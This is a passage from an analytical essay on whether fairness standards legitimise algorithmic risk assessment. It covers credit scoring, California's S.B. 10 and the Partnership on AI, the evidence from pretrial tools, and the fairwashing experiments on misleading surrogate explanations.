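There is better evidence of an effect in credit scoring. From the 1960s, American credit bureaus widely adopted statistical scores in place of reports on a borrower's "character", which relied on personal interviews. In the 1970s, a proposed extension of anti-discrimination law would have banned the scorecards. Ochigame cites Martha Poon's research on how Fair, Isaac & Company, which sold them, used the language of statistical objectivity to avoid the ban and to establish scoring as the proper way for lenders to show that they were complying with the law's definition of fairness.

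The insurers had only needed to keep the law from restricting their formula. Fair, Isaac made its product a way to comply with the law, which gave lenders a new reason to adopt it. In this case the standard helped the practice gain acceptance, although Poon's finding concerns the company's strategy and does not show how close the ban came to passing.

Borrowers may have gained as well. Decisions based on a scorecard can be less prejudiced than an interviewer's, and lenders largely stopped using gender classifications. The law changed what went into a credit decision, but the practice of scoring people continued and expanded.

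### S.B. 10 and the Partnership on AI

In 2018 California's governor, Jerry Brown, signed S.B. 10, a law to replace cash bail with a system that used risk assessment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says every county would have had to class each arrested person as low, medium or high risk. According to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*, most people arrested for misdemeanours would have been released automatically. Jails would have held people accused of violent crimes, and those accused of less serious felonies could have argued their case to a judge.

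Several of the bill's original co-sponsors turned against it before it passed. Human Rights Watch (2018), which also opposed it, reported that the reformers who still supported the bill expected the rule-making to mitigate its problems. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, had to write those rules. *Section 1320.24* of the California Penal Code (2019) required it to define "validation", meaning a test of how well a tool works on the local population, and to address bias in the tools. The legislature had decided that courts would use risk assessment and left the Council to work out how to do it properly.

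Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and the MIT Media Lab was a member. Ochigame, who worked in Ito's research group at the lab, gives an insider's account in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council. The next month, Ochigame and three colleagues objected, opposing both the adoption of risk assessment tools and the technical adjustments that would supposedly make them fair.

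Ochigame quotes the colleagues' emails anonymously. One wrote that the draft seemed to "validate the use of RA [risk assessment]" by treating the issue as a technical one that better data could solve. A second saw a "risk of legitimation via these industry led regulatory efforts". A third agreed with Ochigame that the presence of MIT, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other non-profits "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", since none of them had any power in the Partnership. The group urged Ito to leave, and Ochigame proposed a public statement and a rival alliance.

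Ito stayed but shared some of the concern. In a message to the financier David Siegel, he complained that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" against tools such as pretrial risk scores. According to Ochigame, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder and the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed in January 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort. Neither responded to requests for comment.

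The emails are good evidence that people close to the 2018 paper applied its argument to an ongoing case within months, but weaker evidence of why the Partnership acted as it did. Ochigame thinks the Partnership served companies that preferred mild technical regulation to bans, and mentions that Microsoft lobbied for bias tests on facial recognition while several cities were banning government use of it. But Ochigame also notes that none of the Partnership's major firms sold pretrial tools, because the technology was too controversial and the market too small. Any benefit to them from the California statement would have been indirect.

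Partnership on AI's own documents are more critical of the tools than the word "whitewashing" suggests. Its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which grew out of its work on S.B. 10, sets out ten minimum requirements for responsible use and says that no existing tool would meet all of them if the standards were properly set. One requirement is that the data must measure what the tool claims to predict. To meet it, developers would have to correct arrest records with a second source, such as surveys of crime victims, and the Partnership knew of no tool that did so. "Beyond Legitimation" raises much the same concern about accuracy, and the report makes addressing it a condition of use.

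The report also advises legislatures to compare the tools, wherever feasible, with other possible reforms as well as with the judges and bail system they would replace. One option it gives is to stop using the tools in detention decisions until they meet the requirements. The accompanying press release, Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), recommends that policymakers either avoid the tools altogether for decisions to incarcerate or find ways to resolve the requirements. In it, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn says that, to his organisation's knowledge, no American jurisdiction is close to meeting all ten requirements.

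Ochigame mentions one change that followed the criticism and calls it a "meek concession". The final statement acknowledged that many experts think a risk score alone can never justify detention without an individual hearing.

The disagreement is partly about what happens to an objection when a large group writes a document together. In a short note, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Eckersley, who helped convene the work, recalls that members could not agree on whether the tools would ever be appropriate but did agree on what a tool would need. Someone who thinks courts should never use the tools can sign such a list, and so can someone who expects a good tool next year. The list then goes to officials as the group's shared position, and the question that divided the members gets less attention. The Partnership reported a related fear among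 many members, that standards would be "set with the aim of being easy to meet".

Critics of S.B. 10 took part in the rule-making too. A coalition that included Upturn and the AI Now Institute told the Judicial Council that its draft rules "must be substantially modified" (AI Now Institute, 2018). Critics can give technical advice on a law that has already passed without endorsing it, though officials may later cite the advice as an endorsement.

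### What happened to S.B. 10, and to the tools

The law never took effect. The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold, and in November 2020 voters rejected it as Proposition 25. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) gives the vote against as 56%. Bail companies opposed the measure to stay in business, and law enforcement groups generally opposed it too, while Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California warned of racial bias in the tools, as HuffPost reported. The Partnership's work did not save the law, but the result can't count as a verdict on risk assessment, because the same vote decided whether to keep cash bail.

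The tools spread anyway. Many counties already had them, and in 2019 the legislature provided $75 million for a pilot programme at 17 sites, which eventually assessed 422,151 people. By 2026, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), all 58 of the state's trial courts used pretrial risk assessment, though judges still make the decision. The programme received $70 million a year, which also pays for supervision and services such as court reminders.

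Technical standards came with the expansion. A 2019 law, S.B. 36, required agencies to validate their tools by July 2021 and at least every three years after that, and to publish the results, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) recommends that other states audit their tools every three years, as California does. It points out that a tool will overestimate risk if its data come from before a county introduced new support programmes, which an audit can detect.

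The timing suggests that the standards did not cause the expansion. The legislature had funded the pilot two years before the first validations were due, and the state had other reasons to look for an alternative to cash bail. In 2021 its Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey* that judges must consider what a defendant can afford when setting bail.

The standards did become useful later, when the legislature considered new limits. Assembly Bill 1018 would have regulated automated systems that make or inform important decisions about people. The Judicial Council of California opposed the bill unless the legislature exempted the courts, arguing in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) that the bill "overlooks existing guardrails". In a letter, the Council listed some of these guardrails, including reports on accuracy by race and gender and validation every three years (Judicial Council of California,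 2025). The Council also argued that courts would lose the option of using the tools and that defendants would languish in jail as a result, an argument that did not depend on the tools having been validated.

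## Do the objections to the argument succeed?

California's Judicial Council defended risk assessment partly by describing what would happen without it, and the most serious academic case against the outlook of "Beyond Legitimation" starts the same way. If a court gives up its risk assessment tool, a judge still has to decide whom to jail and may be biased in ways that nobody can check.

### Are judges easier to inspect than algorithms?

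Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) begin *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* with the difficulty of proving discrimination under American law. Someone who alleges discrimination has to show what rule the decision-maker followed, and why. Decision-makers may lie about this, and psychological research suggests that they often don't know the answer themselves. It is also impossible to test how a judge would have treated the same defendant if the defendant were of a different race.

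An investigator can do roughly that with an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that reading the code won't reveal how an algorithm will behave, but anyone with access can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the output changes. They also distinguish two programs that people tend to confuse. The "trainer" takes past data and an objective, such as predicting a salesperson's revenue, and produces the "screener", which scores new applicants. If the screener gives women lower scores, the cause may be the objective, the inputs, or a trainer that worked badly. If none of these explains the gap, it comes from differences that existed before anyone applied.

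Their framework implies that a ban on using race could preserve bias. Suppose that teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Without data on race, an algorithm will treat those letters like any others. With that data, it may learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise its forecasts for them.

Kleinberg and colleagues make all this conditional on the law requiring developers to store the training data and every other component, and to open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They also name arrest records as data that may reflect past discrimination. On these points they are close to Ochigame and colleagues, who also want someone to examine where the data come from.

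Mullainathan, one of the four co-authors, debated these questions with Ochigame in 2019, in a course that Ito taught with Jonathan Zittrain. The students read *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* alongside Ochigame's "The Illusion of Algorithmic Fairness" and discussed whether the two could be reconciled. Ito recalls that the conversation at points became "a lively debate", and that he learned from it the importance of questioning how a problem is framed before trying to solve it. Mullainathan agreed to come back for a longer discussion with Ito's Humanizing AI in Law team.

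The two sides disagree most about the gap that remains once the objective, the inputs and the trainer have been ruled out as causes. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as a fact about society, which the law may or may not require anyone to remedy. Green and Hu object to the gap itself, because they think a court that jails people on account of it punishes them for their circumstances. An audit that finds the gap doesn't settle whether a court should act on it.

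Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reject the comparison with a lone human. Employers and lenders usually make decisions through bureaucracies with written rules and several officials, and good ones also give reasons and hear appeals. Institutions adopted these protections because individuals are biased and their reasoning is hard to inspect. The opacity of human judgment therefore does little to justify a tool that gives no reasons. Automation can also remove the discretion that makes rules bearable. In one automated assessment for home care, for example, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

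This reply works better for credit than for bail. A loan officer mostly applies the bank's policy, but two bail judges in the same courthouse can treat the same defendant very differently. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore have a point about bail that the textbook's reply does not fully answer.

### The New York bail simulation

Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan had already tried to measure how badly judges choose, in a 2018 paper with Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec. They trained a machine learning model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict who would miss court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law. They then compared choices based on its predictions with the judges' own.

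A court never learns whether someone it jailed would have come back, so the researchers estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. They checked their estimates by comparing judges who see similar defendants but differ greatly in strictness. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers use the model to identify the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. They know how the remaining 80 behaved after release and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the lenient judge's remaining 80 missed court, the model's choice of whom to jail was better than the strict judge's.

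In the simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail cut missed court dates, which the paper calls crime in its main New York results, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues expected black and Hispanic defendants to gain most, because nine in ten people in jail were black or Hispanic.

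The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. But Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites a study in which 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using information it lacked.

The simulation used the model's decisions. Courts that adopt these tools nearly always leave the decision to the judge, so the 42% figure does not predict the effect of adoption.

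### What happened when courts adopted the tools

According to research by Megan Stevenson that Narayanan quotes, risk assessment in Kentucky helped white defendants more than black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

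| | Rural county | Urban county | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Released before the tool | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| White defendants released after | 70% | 55% | 64.6% |
| Black defendants released after | 70% | 55% | 57.5% |

A gap of about seven percentage points appears even though no judge treats the two groups differently and the tool may be unbiased. A fairness test of the scores would not detect it. This strongly supports the claim in "Beyond Legitimation" that fairness depends on the setting in which people use a model.

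In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024), the RAND researchers Anwar, Engberg and colleagues report that judges frequently ignore the tools, and that adoption has therefore done little to reduce cash bail or detention. When the tool recommended release, 15% of the judges they studied agreed less than 40% of the time, and 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. Judges in the high-agreement group released more than three times as many defendants as those in the low-agreement group, with no difference in reoffending. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges agreed more often.

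Anwar and colleagues conclude that more people could go free, without making the public less safe, if reluctant judges followed the tool. That may be right, but following a recommendation to release someone just means releasing them, so a lenient judge who never opened the assessment would count as following the tool. The comparison is therefore good evidence that leniency was safe in these courts, but weaker evidence that the tool caused the leniency.

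New York City later got its own tool, which was connected to the simulation. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge that the city's non-profit Criminal Justice Agency supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab's work to build the algorithm. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC’s Pretrial Release Assessment* describes a collaboration between 2017 and 2019 that analysed more than 1.6 million cases and aimed to reduce detention and racial disparities while keeping court appearance rates high.

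The tool was much more lenient than the judges. Across 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, it recommended unconditional release in 88% of all cases and nearly 80% of felony cases, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*. Judges followed those recommendations about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones, as Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports. They were also more likely to ignore a release recommendation when the defendant was black, according to Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*.

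Kleinberg and colleagues had predicted this kind of benefit, noting that an algorithm makes it possible to see exactly where humans override it. A difference in override rates gives defence lawyers and reformers something specific to ask about, though it doesn't prove prejudice, since judges may weigh facts that the tool leaves out. Override rates can be compared only because the tool made a recommendation in each case.

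The best statistical evidence for the tools' defenders comes from the federal courts. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* (Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya, 2024) examined more than 650,000 cases from 2004 to 2024. Racial disparity in recommendations to detain fell by 75%, with a sustained drop after the courts' risk assessment reached full use in 2011. The study covers recommendations rather than actual detention, and it shows only an association, so other changes in those years may have contributed. Lowenkamp works for the federal courts' administrative office, although the article represents only its authors' views.

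Risk scores can also bias judges against poor defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, with or without an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. Judges went from being 13.7 percentage points more likely to incarcerate the affluent to being 16.8 points more likely to incarcerate the poor.

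Still, the evidence does not support a general claim that the tools fill jails or widen racial gaps. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, say such fears lack scientific support, and complain that they have led prominent organisations to change sides and governments to roll back reforms. Leaving decisions to judges can also produce unequal results. In 2017 Massachusetts began requiring judges to consider what a defendant can afford when setting bond. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that the share of white people held in pretrial detention then fell by 40% and the share of black people by 3.1%.

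The argument in "Beyond Legitimation" does not depend on the tools making detention worse. Its warning would also apply if a county installed a validated tool, announced a reform, and went on jailing nearly as many people as before. The RAND finding of little change is consistent with that outcome, though it doesn't show that the announcement reduced pressure for further reform.

### Can measuring disparities help the people who object?

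ProPublica made COMPAS notorious by counting its false alarms. A philosophical objection to preventive detention would probably have drawn less attention. Narayanan, though now a critic of the field, acknowledges that such counts are useful. Researchers can measure bias more easily in one centralised system than in thousands of separate human decisions, and civil rights groups have used these measurements to draw attention to old inequalities. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a tool that had raised concerns about flagging too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan doubts that such changes would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure.

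So measurement can help challengers when their complaint is about a disparity. But Barocas and colleagues point out that advocates who think a system should not exist often attack its disparities, because that argument is easier to make. A firm can then equalise its decisions, which is relatively easy, without addressing the original concern. For example, making facial analysis equally accurate for all races does not address the fear that it will be used for oppression. Barocas and colleagues therefore put legitimacy before every other fairness question in their chapter. They argue that debating how a fundamentally unjust institution distributes its decisions is "at best a waste of time" and may help prop up the institution.

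Hiring software is Narayanan's main example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but to Narayanan's knowledge none has let outsiders test whether the products can predict job performance. An invented case shows why a bias audit can't replace that test. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each applicant. It passes half of the men and half of the women, and within each sex it passes half of the good candidates and half of the bad ones. Selection rates and error rates are the same for both sexes, so the program does well on several standard measures of fairness even though its choices are random. Real products may be close to random too. A tool called Retorio gave a candidate's video a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

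The hiring case resembles what Ochigame and colleagues feared. A fairness test helps sell a practice and gives the employer a legal defence, while nobody asks whether the practice makes sense.

Narayanan concludes that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He is an insider who co-wrote the field's textbook and describes the experience as an "exercise in disillusionment", but he bases his conclusion on examples rather than a systematic count. He also asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Jailing people for crimes they might commit would have been just as open to objection, but the measurement that caused the scandal would have counted in the tool's favour.

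### Judging each system against its alternatives

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, think critics of this kind can argue themselves into a position they can't defend. They reject both "sociotechnical dogmatism", the belief that better technology will solve social problems, and "sociotechnical skepticism", which focuses on technology's harms. They propose "sociotechnical pragmatism", which means judging a system by what it does in a particular setting, compared with the options available there. On this view, it makes no sense to oppose AI "on principle".

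The objectors accept the textbook's point that the usual alternative to a predictive model is a bureaucracy, but they conclude from it that quantifying is worthwhile, because bureaucracies are biased too and their bias can be measured. American agencies often allocate social benefits by broad categories, which treat people with different needs alike, and a predictive model might sometimes do better. If critics refuse to quantify, the decision goes back to the institutions whose prejudiced records they complained about.

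Watson and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs with a chart that plots accuracy against fairness. The best available rules form a *Pareto frontier*, where improving one measure means worsening the other. They quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who argue that every decision rule has a place on such a chart, and that thinking about fairness less quantitatively only obscures the rule's position.

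This is a good argument against people who think computation can never serve justice. It is weaker against "Beyond Legitimation", which makes nearly the same demand when it asks researchers to examine a model in its social context. The disagreement is over who chooses the alternatives and the measures used to compare them. Californians who voted on S.B. 10 had to choose between risk tools and cash bail, although a county could also release almost everyone and pay for transport and reminders. A chart of accuracy against racial equality doesn't show how a week in jail affects the person held.

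A study by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, which Narayanan describes, offers a way to add that axis. It asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short stays in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. Narayanan says other methods might give different weights. But if the result is even roughly right, it undercuts the comparison with judges, because jailing 58 people instead of 100 is an improvement but the court must still justify jailing those 58.

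The survey is also evidence against distrusting all quantitative work. Stevenson and Mayson measured something that most of the literature had left out, and this led them to a more radical conclusion about detention than the one in the introduction to "Beyond Legitimation".

### Has anyone measured legitimation?

The claim that technical standards make practices more acceptable is a claim about cause and effect, so a sceptic can fairly ask for data. The closest experiments concern a related trick. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues imagine a company whose black-box model treats two groups unequally. When people demand an explanation, the company trains a second, simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to imitate the first. Many developers do this honestly, but this company also requires the surrogate to look fairer than the original, and then presents it as the explanation.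 A program called LaundryML automates the search for such surrogates.

The trick works because changing a few decisions can hide a large disparity. Suppose a model flags 200 of 500 people in group A and 100 of 500 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The surrogate copies every decision except that it clears 25 of the flagged people in A and flags 25 more in B. It therefore flags 35% of A and 25% of B, which halves the gap. It still agrees with the original on 950 of 1,000 people, a *fidelity* of 95%.

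Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four datasets: American incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, Taiwanese credit card defaults and the COMPAS records from Florida. They trained black-box models on two-thirds of each dataset, then built surrogate models for a "suing group" of people who might contest the black-box models' decisions. They repeated this under 300 limits on unfairness, using four statistical definitions of unfairness.

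Surrogates built with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, could show less than half the unfairness of the original at a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for marketing, 90% for credit and 81% for COMPAS. The COMPAS result is the most troubling despite its lower fidelity, because the black-box models trained on those records had false positive rates that differed by 25 to 31 percentage points between black and white defendants. A surrogate could show less than half of that difference while matching more than four in five of the black-box model's decisions.

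Aïvodji and colleagues found that the explanation's fidelity stayed comparable when it was tried on other people and when the company updated its model, so auditors cannot rely on a drop in fidelity to catch the company. They suggest calculating how fair and how unfair a surrogate could look while still imitating the model closely. The wider that range, the more room the company has to mislead. They also cite other researchers who manipulated LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining single decisions, to understate a model's unfairness. In 2024, Watson and colleagues listed fairwashing among the field's well-documented risks, along with the worry that auditors will go easy on clients they want to keep.

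These experiments show that a misleading explanation is easy to make and hard to detect from the explanation alone. An auditor who could query the original model would immediately find the 20-point gap in the invented example, which is a good reason for the access rules that Kleinberg and colleagues want. But the experiments had no human audience, so they can't show whether anyone would believe the explanation or drop an objection because of it. They also involve deceit, whereas "Beyond Legitimation" is about how an honest developer can make detention look like a settled question by building a tool that does meet the standard.

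There is little direct evidence for that effect. Narayanan observes that many scholars assert or imply that small improvements forestall deeper reform, and he calls this claim "hard to test empirically". In both the history of credit scoring and the Judicial Council's use of its own validation rules, institutions relied on technical standards to defend a practice, but neither example shows how many people the standards persuaded.

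An experiment could test part of the claim. Researchers could describe the same pretrial scheme to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group that the scheme's forecasting tool had passed a fairness audit, and ask both whether courts should detain people based on a forecast. The informative answers would come from people who had said beforehand that they objected to such detention regardless of error rates. If learning of the audit changed their minds, it would have done so without addressing their reason for objecting. Even a clear result would not cover legislators and judges, whose acceptance matters more to whether a practice survives and who are much harder to assign to groups at random.
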